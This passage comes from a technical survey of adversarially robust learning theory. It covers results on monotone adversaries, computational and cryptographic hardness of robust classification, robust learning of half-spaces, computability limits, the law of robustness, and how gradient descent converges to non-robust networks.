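But the learners are only partly to blame. In the examples of Larsen and colleagues, a majority vote over the whole class makes no errors, which left open whether some cleverer learner could always keep the clean rate. Mehrotra settled this in August 2026. According to Johny's account, the optimal rate for d ≥ 2 is

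(d/n) log(en/d),

up to a constant factor, and the lower bound covers randomised and improper learners. For d = 1, the optimal rate remains 1/n. So the votes lose a logarithmic factor that no learner can avoid on every class, and ERM is optimal against this adversary up to a constant. The constant error of the one-inclusion graph, in contrast, is a fault of that learner.

Mehrotra's hard class resembles the two circles. Its inputs are pairs of a point and a line through it, in a finite geometry where every line has q + 1 points and every point lies on q + 1 lines. One way to use it is as follows:

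1. One target, for a point p, gives the label 0 to all pairs that contain p. Another, for a line L through p, gives the label 1 to all pairs that contain L. The clean inputs are the pairs with p in the first case and the pairs with L in the second.
2. The two groups of pairs share only the pair (p, L), on which the targets disagree. On all the other pairs in both groups, the targets agree.
3. If the clean sample misses (p, L), the adversary adds the rest of the other group, with enough copies to make the two cases look alike. The learner then has to guess the label of (p, L), which has probability 1/(q + 1).

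If q is of order n/log n, the sample usually misses some pair, and the adversary can base its attack on that pair without seeing the learner's random bits. The learner's error is then of order (log n)/n.

For many familiar classes, however, a simple deterministic learner is immune to attacks that add correctly labelled examples. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if such additions can only shrink the set of inputs on which it errs. Its error is then never higher than if it had trained on the clean sample alone.

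The Closure algorithm is one such learner. It outputs 1 only on inputs where every hypothesis that fits the sample outputs 1, so it never outputs 1 wrongly. Further examples can only rule out hypotheses, so the region where the algorithm outputs 1 can grow but never shrink. The textbook algorithm for monotone conjunctions is a special case.

Closure has expected error at most (21d + 34)/n against any monotone adversary when the sets on which the hypotheses output 1 are closed under intersection, as they are for conjunctions, intervals and axis-aligned rectangles. For instance, the class of functions that output 1 on at most two inputs has VC dimension 2, so the bound is 76/n. Mehrotra's class also has VC dimension 2, yet every learner's worst-case error there is at least of order (log n)/n. The VC dimension alone therefore does not determine whether correct additions do harm. Half-spaces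 are not closed under intersection, and it remains open whether some other insertion-stable learner achieves the clean rate for them.

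## Learners with limited computation

The bounds for bagging limit the number of examples and calls to RERM but not the time each call takes, which may include a search through the whole hypothesis class. Other theorems cover learners that have limited computing time, or that only have to halt, and show that they fail on tasks that an unlimited learner can solve from a modest sample.

### Four explanations for fragile classifiers

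Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive explanations for why all known classifiers were vulnerable to small perturbations:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough, but finding the classifier takes too much computing time.
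4. An efficient method exists, but nobody has discovered it.

Their paper gives evidence that a shortage of data is not what makes robust learning hard, and it constructs a task on which the obstacle is computing time. It uses the fixed-label definition of robustness, under which a classifier must still give the original input's correct label after the input is perturbed.

The argument about data uses the standard bound for finite classes. If the task is one of N candidates, each with its own robust classifier, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to rule out every classifier that is not robust on the true task. With 2^1000 candidates, on the order of 1,000 examples are enough, but a learner that checks the candidates one at a time may have to go through about 10^301 of them. A similar bound holds for data that a neural network could have generated from random noise, with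 the number of weights times the number of layers replacing log N, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Statistical queries

Proofs that a task requires a long computation usually depend on unproved assumptions. Bubeck and colleagues avoid such assumptions by using Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, in which the learner submits queries instead of seeing training examples. Each query is a function that gives every labelled input a number between 0 and 1, and the learner receives the average of that function over the distribution, with an error of at most τ. Later queries may depend on earlier answers. A learner with about T/τ² examples could answer T such queries itself, so a small τ corresponds to a large sample.

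Gradient descent fits the statistical query model because each coordinate of the gradient is an average over examples. Bubeck and colleagues also count logistic regression and support vector machines among the methods covered. Nearest-neighbour rules fall outside the model because their predictions depend on individual training examples. Solving linear equations also falls outside it, and this method identifies parity functions efficiently even though doing so with statistical queries takes exponentially many of them. As of 2018, the only known efficient algorithms for problems with exponential statistical query lower bounds relied on linear equations over finite fields.

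### A task with hidden directions

The hard task uses pairs of distributions on a line whose values are easy to tell apart but whose averages are nearly the same. For example, suppose A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian, yet every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. Distributions with more values can match more moments of the Gaussian, and the gap between their values is of order 1/√m when they match m moments.

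Bubeck and colleagues build a task in d dimensions from such a pair, with a little noise added to smooth the distributions:

1. Choose k hidden directions at right angles to one another. Along each of them, inputs labelled 0 follow A and inputs labelled 1 follow B. In all other directions, every input follows a Gaussian.
2. A classifier that knows the hidden directions can check each one and take a majority vote. Typical inputs with different labels differ in most of the k directions, so they are at least on the order of √(k/m) apart, and the vote withstands perturbations of that order.
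3. A query gets almost the same answer for both labels unless it happens to pick out the hidden directions. Each query does so for only a tiny fraction of the possible choices, so the learner needs exponentially many queries.
4. Finally, add a coordinate that is 0 for inputs labelled 0 and a small number ρ for the rest. A linear classifier can now read off the label, but an adversary who can move an input by more than ρ can erase this coordinate.

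A learner with unlimited computation needs a number of examples proportional to d to find a classifier that is robust on 99% of inputs. A statistical-query learner needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the tolerance τ is exponentially small in a power of d.

The robust classifier tolerates only perturbations that are small compared with the inputs. The inputs have length about √d, while the size of the tolerated perturbation can grow almost, but not quite, as fast as √(log d). For d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the input length is 1,000 and the tolerated perturbation is less than 4.

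A learner with the right hidden directions built in needs no queries. But the averaging argument for symmetric learners implies that a statistical-query learner fails on any choice of directions fixed in advance if it is symmetric under rotations.

### Theorems for every polynomial-time learner

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers all polynomial-time learners under a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose inputs labelled 1 are n-bit outputs of a generator with seeds of n/2 bits, and inputs labelled 0 are random n-bit strings. The generator has at most 2^(n/2) outputs, so a random string is almost never close to any of them. For large n, a classifier that compares an input with every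 possible output can therefore tolerate flips in about 5% of the bits. But no efficient program can classify even unperturbed strings much better than chance.

A fifth explanation is that a robust classifier exists but no efficient program can compute it. To get a task that does have an efficient classifier, the paper uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, whose secret key is two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can efficiently recognise the generator's outputs. Doing so without the primes would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, a standard assumption about how hard it is to recognise squares modulo the product of two unknown primes. A learner with unlimited computation needs only about as many examples as the key has bits. As before, an extra coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy without an adversary.

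The follow-up by Bubeck and colleagues describes the resulting classifier as both efficient and robust to very large perturbations. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that no known classifier for the task is both. With the key, a program can only test whether a given string is an output. If the adversary has flipped some bits, the program must test every nearby string. A 1,000-bit string has 167 million strings within three flips and about 2.7 × 10^23 within ten.

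Degwekar and colleagues solve this problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a program can recover a message after many of its bits have changed. They also replace the generator with a pseudorandom function F, whose values look random to anyone without its key. An input labelled 0 encodes a random string x followed by F(x), and an input labelled 1 encodes x followed by the opposite bit. Each input also has an extra bit, outside the code, that gives the label. A classifier with the key can decode the input and check whether the last bit of the message is F(x). Once the adversary erases the extra bit, a learner without the key has to predict F at a new x and can do no better than guess.

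Another of their tasks has no added bit. Inputs labelled 0 are strings from a random linear code, and inputs labelled 1 are such strings with every bit flipped. A learner can separate the two with linear algebra, and can even generate new examples of each kind. If an adversary flips a few random bits, the task becomes learning parity with noise, which cryptographers assume to be hard.

| Construction | Learners covered | Unproved assumption | Perturbation that a known efficient classifier tolerates |
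|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | Statistical-query learners | None | Any constant length, for inputs of length about √d |
| Blum–Blum–Shub generator | All polynomial-time learners | Quadratic residuosity | A constant number of flipped bits |
| Pseudorandom function and code | All polynomial-time learners | One-way functions exist | One eighth of the bits |
| Random linear code | All polynomial-time learners | Parity with noise is hard to learn | On the order of √m of m bits |

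One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and their existence is the weakest of these cryptographic assumptions. Each task in the table has an efficient robust classifier, and the difficulty is in finding the key or the hidden directions. The theorems are therefore not evidence that robustness itself is impossible. They are also asymptotic, so they do not determine how long a learner needs on images of a fixed size.

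### What a hard natural task would imply

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse: if an efficient robust classifier exists for some task but no efficient learner can find one, then one-way functions exist. When the adversary perturbs the examples of each label, the two resulting distributions are far apart, since the robust classifier separates them, but no efficient learner can distinguish them. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function.

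The converse explains why theorems about all polynomial-time learners need an assumption. An unconditional proof that no polynomial-time learner succeeds at such a task would show that one-way functions exist and therefore that P ≠ NP. Degwekar and colleagues also use the converse to suggest that efficient robust learning methods exist for natural tasks but have not yet been found, since they would be surprised if image classification yielded new cryptography.

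However, the converse applies only to hard tasks, defined as those on which a single efficient adversary reduces every efficient learner to almost pure guessing. Image classification might not meet that definition, even if image classifiers remain far from robust.

### Half-spaces with wrong labels

Half-spaces are a more natural test than tasks designed around a secret. Earlier work gave polynomial-time proper learners for half-spaces in the realizable case and when each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability. The problem becomes difficult when the wrong labels can follow any pattern.

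*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies learners with limited computation for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. A half-space is robust at an input if the input lies on the correct side of the boundary and more than γ away from it, where γ is the farthest the adversary can move the input. Robust learning is therefore equivalent to the older problem of learning with a margin γ. Matching the best half-space exactly is known to be intractable, so the learner is allowed a robust risk of up to 1 + δ times the lowest possible, plus ε, and only has to withstand a slightly smaller perturbation, (1 − ν)γ.

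The algorithm uses an online learner that revises its half-space after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes on examples that the best half-space classifies with margin γ.

1. Find the training examples that the current half-space gets wrong, pick one at random, and give it to the online learner.
2. The pick is useful if the best half-space classifies that example correctly. As long as the current half-space makes more than 1 + δ times as many errors as the best one, at least a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of those errors are useful picks.
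3. After at most M useful picks, the online learner has run out of mistakes and must have reached a good half-space. The algorithm doesn't know which picks were useful, so it restarts many times, stops each run at a random point, and keeps the best result.

About (4/δ)^(M+1) runs are enough, which is 9 × 10^18 for δ = 0.5 and M = 20. If each input has d coordinates between −1 and 1 and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to γ, M is of order log d/(ν²γ²). For fixed δ and ν, the running time is then d raised to a power of order 1/γ², although the number of examples grows only with log d. If the perturbations instead have bounded Euclidean length, the running time is exponential in 1/γ² but polynomial in d.

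Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a proper learner cannot do much better against changes to every coordinate if the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis states that any algorithm needs exponential time to distinguish satisfiable logical formulas of a standard type from formulas in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. Under this hypothesis, the exponent of d must grow in proportion to 1/γ² if ν is a small enough constant and the learner's risk must be at most 1.5 times the lowest possible.

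The proof turns a puzzle with k variables into a distribution of examples. A half-space that encodes an answer to the puzzle divides a total weight of 1 evenly among k coordinates, and each example adds these weights with random signs. If the answer solves the puzzle, the weights merge in groups before receiving signs. With k = 400 and groups of four, the signed sum of the 100 merged weights of 1/100 is typically about 0.1. If the puzzle is far from solvable, the 400 weights of 1/400 stay separate, and their signed sum is typically about 0.05. A solution therefore doubles the margin, and a fast learner could use this difference to detect solvable puzzles.

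This argument works only for proper learners, because a half-space with few errors shows that the puzzle has a solution, but some other kind of classifier might make few errors even if no half-space does. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), which studies the same problem for Euclidean perturbations, left open the precise running time for improper learners.

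### Assumptions about the inputs

Restricting the input distribution is another way to gain efficiency. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025), by Lange and Vasilyan, assumes a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. It separately measures the classifier's ordinary error and its boundary volume, which is the probability that some perturbation of length at most r changes the classifier's output. Robust risk is at most the sum of these two quantities. With arbitrary label noise, the paper's improper learner produces a classifier whose error is within order ε of the best half-space's and whose boundary volume is at most order r + ε. The sample size is d raised to a power of about 1/ε².

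The usual method for this kind of problem fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by its sign. The resulting classifier can be as accurate as the best robust classifier without being robust itself, because the sign of a polynomial can change in many places.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) extended efficient robust learning well beyond half-spaces. For Gaussian inputs, its learner outputs a function whose ordinary error is within ε of the best achieved by any function with boundary volume at most Kr for every r. The output's own boundary volume is of order Kr. Half-spaces satisfy the Kr bound with K = 1, and intersections of s half-spaces satisfy it with K of order √(log s).

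The learner must determine how much its polynomial can vary within distance r of an input x, but computing the maximum of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues avoid this computation with a method that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed. They add a variable a and look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that never changes faster when x moves than it increases with a. Q therefore cannot increase when x moves to any point y within distance r while a falls from r to 0. This makes Q(x, r) an upper bound on Q(y, 0) for every such y, and Q(x, −r) is similarly a lower bound. The constraint on Q is convex, so a standard optimisation method can enforce it in a slightly relaxed form.

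The prediction is 1 if Q(x, 0) exceeds a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1. If the two bounds for some x are 0.30 and 0.45, a perturbation can change the prediction only if the threshold falls between them, and the probability of that is 0.15. Keeping the average gap between the bounds small therefore keeps the boundary volume small. The full algorithm also smooths the polynomial and uses different thresholds in different regions.

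When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is d raised to a power of about K²/ε². Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, this matches the lower bound for statistical-query learners that need not return a robust classifier, so requiring robustness adds little to the running time. The exponent is still large, of order 100 for K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

The assumption about the inputs is necessary for a class this broad. Without it, the inputs could be exponentially many strings from an error-correcting code, so far apart that every labelling of them is robust. A learner would then need exponentially many examples, however much computing time it had.

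For half-spaces, requiring a proper learner can even help under such assumptions. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives a polynomial-time learner that returns a half-space whose error is at most a constant times the best possible, plus ε. The paper doesn't consider test-time perturbations. But when the inputs are log-concave with variance 1 in every direction, every half-space has a boundary volume of at most 2r, so the learned half-space is automatically robust to small perturbations.

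| Setting for half-spaces | Inputs | Wrong labels | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier proper learners | Any | None, or random | Half-space | Polynomial |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, every coordinate perturbed | Any, with bounded coordinates | Arbitrary | Half-space | d to a power of order 1/γ² |
| Lange and colleagues, with r at most of order ε | Gaussian | Arbitrary | Any classifier | d to a power of about 1/ε² |
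| Proper learner of 2026 | Log-concave | Arbitrary | Half-space, error within a constant factor | Polynomial |

### Learners that only have to halt

A much weaker restriction is that the learner be a program that eventually halts, and that the classifiers it returns be programs that halt on every input. Gourdeau and colleagues studied this restriction in 2024. A program can always check whether a hypothesis is right on a training example by running it, but checking that it is also right on every perturbation an adversary could make may require running it on infinitely many inputs.

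Their main construction hides an undecidable question in the perturbation sets. Take a formula of first-order logic, number all possible proofs with odd numbers, and consider three inputs:

| Input | Label | Probability | What the adversary can substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 | a or any odd number |
| b | 1 | 1/6 | Only b |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | c, b, or the number of any proof of the formula |

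Since c can become b, no classifier is robust on both. If the formula has no proof, the best choice is to give up robustness on b by answering 0 there, for a robust risk of 1/6. If it has a proof, a and c also share a perturbation, and the best choice is to give up robustness on c and answer 1 at b, for a risk of 1/3. A learner that comes within 1/7 of the lowest risk must therefore answer 1 at b if the formula has a proof and 0 if it doesn't. By running such a learner on every possible sample of a sufficient size and weighting the results by probability, a program could decide for every formula whether it has a proof, which Church's theorem rules out.

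In the agnostic case, no program can robustly learn the hypothesis class in this construction, even improperly. The class has VC dimension 1, and a program can learn it when there is no adversary. A learner with no limits on computation can robustly learn it, even properly. A program can also check whether one given input is a perturbation of another.

Computability also limits the use of RERM as a subroutine. If a program can list the hypotheses and compute their robust errors, it can carry out RERM in the realizable case by trying one hypothesis after another until one fits. In the agnostic case, it may never be able to rule out a better hypothesis later in the list. Gourdeau and colleagues construct a class on which no program can carry out agnostic RERM, even though robust errors are computable. On another class, some robust errors are not computable, but a program can still learn by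 searching only hypotheses whose errors it can compute.

Restricting the learner to programs also strengthens the no-free-lunch argument, because another program can find the hard task. Suppose we have 2m pairs of inputs, where the inputs in each pair share a perturbation and inputs from different pairs do not conflict. For a learner with m examples, the search works as follows:

1. List the perturbations of both inputs in each pair until a shared one appears.
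2. For each of the 2^(2m) ways of choosing one input from each pair, with its label, run the learner on all (2m)^m possible samples.
3. Count its errors at the shared perturbations, and stop at a choice for which the expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

The search takes at most 256 runs when m = 2 and can take about 10^19 when m = 10, but it still halts. The hard task depends on the learner, as in the general theorem, but here a program can compute it from the learner's code.

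Gourdeau and colleagues use this search to prove that if a program robustly learns a class, a computable version of the class's robust shattering dimension must be finite. If m is large enough, the learner's guarantee rules out failure of this size on any labelling that some hypothesis in the class fits robustly. The search still finds a labelling on which the learner fails, so no hypothesis in the class fits that labelling robustly. Finiteness of the computable dimension requires a program that finds such a labelling for any such set of pairs, and the search is one.

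## Learners that fit noisy labels or are trained by gradient descent

Several classifiers often fit the same training data, and a limit on computing time does not determine which one a learner returns. Other theorems restrict that choice. Some cover every learner whose classifier fits noisy labels, and others cover neural networks trained by gradient descent on a standard loss. Both restrictions exclude the learner that ignores its data and always returns the target classifier, so a theorem can specify in advance a task on which the learners it covers fail.

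### The law of robustness

When the labels are −1 and 1, a network computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign. The Lipschitz constant L of f is its steepest slope, so the scores of two inputs at distance r differ by at most Lr. For example, if f(x) = 1 and L = 2, no perturbation shorter than 1/2 can change the prediction at x. A small L therefore guarantees robustness wherever the score is far from zero.

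Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models lose this guarantee when they fit noise:

*If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in D dimensions with a mean squared error below the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nD/p).*

This version omits logarithmic factors and a factor of ε/σ, where σ² is the noise level and ε is how far the error falls below it. Fitting the labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them while keeping L constant takes about nD.

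The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses:

1. Fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. To fit the labels, f must equal 1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the rest.
2. Under the distributions that the theorem covers, f is close to its average at most inputs. The average cannot be close to both 1 and −1, so f takes one of these values with probability at most about e^(−D/L²).
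3. About n/2 independent inputs must all take that rare value. Ignoring constants in the exponent, f therefore fits the sample with probability at most e^(−nD/L²).
4. If we round the parameters to a suitable precision, the model can represent only about e^p functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nD/L², which gives the bound.

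The bound is close to the best possible. A model can fit all the labels with a constant L by placing a smooth bump of the right sign at each training input, and n(D + 1) numbers are enough to describe the bumps.

### Noise, isoperimetry and bounded weights

The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. It is 1 if the labels are coin tosses and 0.36 if each label is wrong with probability 10%. The theorem needs noise because without it, the target might be a smooth function that the model can represent and that fits the data perfectly.

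The second step uses isoperimetry. This property requires that every function with Lipschitz constant L differ from its average by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−Dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere have this property if their typical length is about 1. Mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions are also allowed.

Later work weakens this condition. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, but their bound of order √(n/p) lacks the factor D. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/D) that does not depend on the number of parameters, but n^(1/D) is only 1.014 for 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026), Peter keeps the original rate for some distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian,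 if p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. The bound is weaker for much larger models, and Peter shows that this loss is unavoidable for some of these distributions.

The law requires bounded weights because a single real number with enough digits can encode an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that matches at least three quarters of the labels in an exponentially large random sample. Its Lipschitz constant is of order D^(3/2), far below the minimum the law would require. The network needs a contrived activation function, which is the function each unit applies to its input.

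*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves, up to one logarithmic factor, that no bound on the weights is necessary for two-layer networks with a piecewise linear activation, such as the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit bends the network's graph along a flat boundary. Bends along different boundaries cannot cancel, so a network with a small L can have only small bends, however large its weights are.

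The original law applies to squared error. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended it to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement for classifiers of about nD parameters. With fewer, a classifier that fits the data must have either a large Lipschitz constant or low confidence in its predictions.

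### The law applied to handwritten digits

The MNIST dataset has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, so nD is about 47 million. If the law applied with D = 784 and a constant of 1, a network with 470,000 parameters that fits the training data below the noise level would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. Lowering this bound to 1 would take 47 million parameters.

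But the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke take the effective dimension to be between 15 and 150, so nD is between about 1 million and 10 million. They compare this range with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images, not the Lipschitz constant.

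The law describes how the required size grows with n and D, but because of its constants it does not give a useful minimum size for an MNIST network. Peter's version of the original theorem has an explicit factor of 1/512 and replaces p with Q, which is p times a logarithm plus a small term. Even with D = 784 and the largest possible ε of 1, the bound exceeds 1 only if Q is below 180.

A large L also does not prove that a network has high robust risk, because only a few test inputs may be close enough for the adversary to reach the steep part of the function.

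### Learners that do not fit the noise

The law does not constrain a learner that leaves the noise unfitted. If each label is +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, the constant score 0 has a mean squared error of 1, which is the noise level, and a Lipschitz constant of 0. More generally, a function that returns the average label at each input has a training error close to σ², so the law does not limit how smooth it can be.

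Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter on adversarial training as support. Compressing a large network into a small one after training does not avoid the law, because the small network still fits the noise. The size of the original network can lower the bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Mislabelled examples and robust risk

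In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) bound the robust risk itself. They assume that each training label is wrong with probability η and that the learner interpolates, meaning its classifier matches every training label, including the wrong ones. They use fixed-label robustness and measure test errors against the correct labels.

Suppose that N balls of radius r/2 cover all possible inputs and that the adversary can move an input by up to r. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/4 if the sample contains at least

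(8N/η) · log(2N/δ)

examples. The reason is that any two points in the same ball are at most r apart. Once a ball contains a mislabelled training example, the adversary can move any other input in the ball to that example. If the input's correct label differs from the wrong label there, the classifier makes an error.

For inputs between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, ten balls are enough to cover the range. If 10% of the labels are wrong and δ = 0.05, the theorem then requires about 4,800 examples. For images with 784 pixels that can each change by 0.2, covering the whole range of pixel values takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548. Yet in earlier experiments, label noise made networks trained on only 50,000 MNIST images much less robust.

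Paleka and Sanyal show that no proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, and the target depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. A classifier can fit the mislabelled training examples and return the correct label everywhere else. In high dimensions, a random test input is almost never close to any of those examples or to the target's boundary. The robust risk therefore tends to zero as D grows, even with 1.01^D training examples, which is about 19 trillion for D = 3,072. The classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output changes abruptly at each mislabelled example, but its robust risk is still low.

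Paleka and Sanyal conclude that explaining the experiments requires assumptions about the data, the model or the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to choose some classifiers that fit the training data over others. Their example uses inputs on a line in the plane. One class of classifiers fits each mislabelled point with an extremely narrow interval and stays robust at most inputs. The other uses T-shaped regions whose stem reaches the mislabelled point and whose wide bar lies just off the line. An adversary can move many correctly labelled inputs up into the bar, so a few mislabelled examples are enough to cause a large robust risk. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that label noise also harms two-layer networks at sample sizes polynomial in the dimension and the number of units.

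The kind of noise also matters. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a network that fitted human labelling mistakes at a rate of about 9% was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Random mistakes at the same rate did more harm. Human mistakes tend to fall on unusual images, which probably have few other images nearby. Paleka and Sanyal also cite evidence that adversarial training does not memorise label noise, in which case their theorem does not cover it.

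### Networks with random weights

Bubeck and Sellke suspect that versions of the law hold without noise, but say proving them would require studying how learning algorithms behave during training. One line of research starts with untrained networks, whose weights are all random.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends earlier results from fully connected to convolutional networks. In the simplest case, the network is fully connected and has an odd activation, so reversing the sign of a unit's input reverses the sign of its output. For any fixed input with 10,000 coordinates, there is at least a 97% probability that the network's score is either exactly zero or changes sign under some perturbation of at most 12% of the input's length.

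Rotating the input does not change the distribution of a random first layer, so the proof can fix the network and treat the input as a random point on a sphere. Since the network is odd, its score is positive on half of the sphere and negative on the other half, apart from any zeros. By concentration of measure, almost every point is close to both halves. Daniely proves a similar result for random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth.

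These results concern changes in an untrained network's output, whatever the correct label is. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that properties of random networks may not hold after training.

### Where gradient descent leads

Vardi and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks trained on the logistic or exponential loss. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow makes the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to a stationary point of the following problem:

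*Make the sum of the squared weights as small as possible while keeping the score at least 1 on every training example labelled 1 and at most −1 on every example labelled −1.*

A stationary point satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. Vardi and colleagues show that, for suitable data, every stationary point is a non-robust network.

For an example adapted from theirs, take 2,500 inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to one another, with half of them labelled 1. Two networks with one unit per input both give every example a score equal to its label:

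- In the first, each unit has a negative bias, so it responds only to inputs near its own training example. Changing any prediction takes a perturbation of length at least 50.
- In the second, the biases are zero and the weights between the input and the units are half as large. Every training input is then on the verge of activating all the other units. A perturbation of length 5.7 can activate all 1,250 units for the opposite label slightly, and together they reverse the prediction.

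The second network's sum of squared weights, including biases, is about half the first's. Minimising that sum therefore favours the second network, which is less robust.

The general theorem assumes n training inputs of length √D, with each label making up at least a fixed share of the sample. It also requires n to be at most (D + 1)/(3(M + 1)), where M is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. Under these assumptions, an adversary can change the prediction on every training example with a single vector, whose length is at most on the order of √(D/n), by subtracting it from inputs labelled 1 and adding it to the rest. However, a network with at least n units can be robust to perturbations of order √D on the same data.

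Making the network wider does not make it robust, and the theorem holds for any starting weights. If training began with a scaled-up copy of the robust network, the direction of the weights would still converge to that of a non-robust one. The theorems about symmetry may not cover a learner with a preference in its starting weights, but this theorem's conclusion still applies if training continues long enough.

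Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random inputs in up to 1,000 dimensions, with as many as D^1.5 examples, more than their theorem covers. The predicted perturbation still worked on all the examples with scores closest to zero, which made up at least 92% of each training set. Widths from 100 to 8,000 units gave similar results. But they trained until the loss fell below 10^(−30), far longer than ordinary training.

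### New inputs from clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends that theorem from attacks on training examples to attacks on new test inputs. The data come from k clusters, each with a single label and Gaussian noise around its centre. The centres have length √D and are nearly at right angles, and the sample contains at least k(ln D)² examples.

In this setting, gradient flow that reaches a low training loss converges to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But if each label has a constant fraction of the clusters, a single perturbation of length O(√(D/k)), added or subtracted depending on the label, changes the prediction on almost all new inputs. A network with one unit per cluster is also accurate and withstands perturbations of length √D/8. The trained network responds to small movements towards any of the k centres,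 and the perturbation combines these movements.

| Data, with inputs or cluster centres of length √D | Perturbation a robust network withstands | Perturbation that defeats the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| About D nearly orthogonal training inputs | Order √D | Constant length |
| About √D random training inputs | Order √D | About D^(1/4) |
| About √D clusters with random centres | Order √D | About D^(1/4) |

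The last two rows omit logarithmic factors.

If the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule, which falls outside the restriction, labels the same data correctly and withstands perturbations of order √D. The sample therefore contains enough information for a robust classifier, and the network fails because of how it is trained. It does not fail for lack of parameters, so the size required by the law of robustness does not guarantee robustness.

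The theorem's assumptions are strict at moderate dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, exactly orthogonal cluster centres and noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate, Frei and colleagues' condition allows at most 26 clusters. If the standard deviation is 1, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. The theorem therefore does not cover typical image classifiers, though it is evidence about what gradient training tends to do.

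### Training on perturbed examples

Changing the training objective can change the outcome. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) compares standard and adversarial training on data made of many patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the correct class, such as a cat's ears. Most contain only a weak feature, such as fur texture, which is about as strong as the noise. The adversary can change each coordinate by about the strength of a weak feature. This is enough to replace a weak feature with the corresponding feature of another class, but it has little effect on a strong one.

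Li and Li prove that standard gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the weak features. Early in training, the network's activation function grows with the cube of its input, so a feature's effect on the weights depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. For example, a feature of strength 10 in one patch gives a sum of 1,000, while a feature of strength 1 in 10,000 patches gives 10,000. The trained network is accurate on clean data, but an adversary can defeat it by changing the weak features.

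Li and Li's version of adversarial training first moves each training example one gradient step in the direction that lowers the score of its correct class, then trains the network on the altered examples by gradient descent. They prove that this suppresses the weak features and strengthens the robust ones. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN support this account.

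This result does not show that adversarial training would find the robust network on the clusters of Frei and colleagues, because the data and architecture differ. But the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues do not rule out that adversarial training would succeed there, since they concern gradient flow on a loss computed from unperturbed examples. The law of robustness applies to any training objective, so it also covers an adversarially trained network that fits noisy labels with error below the noise level.
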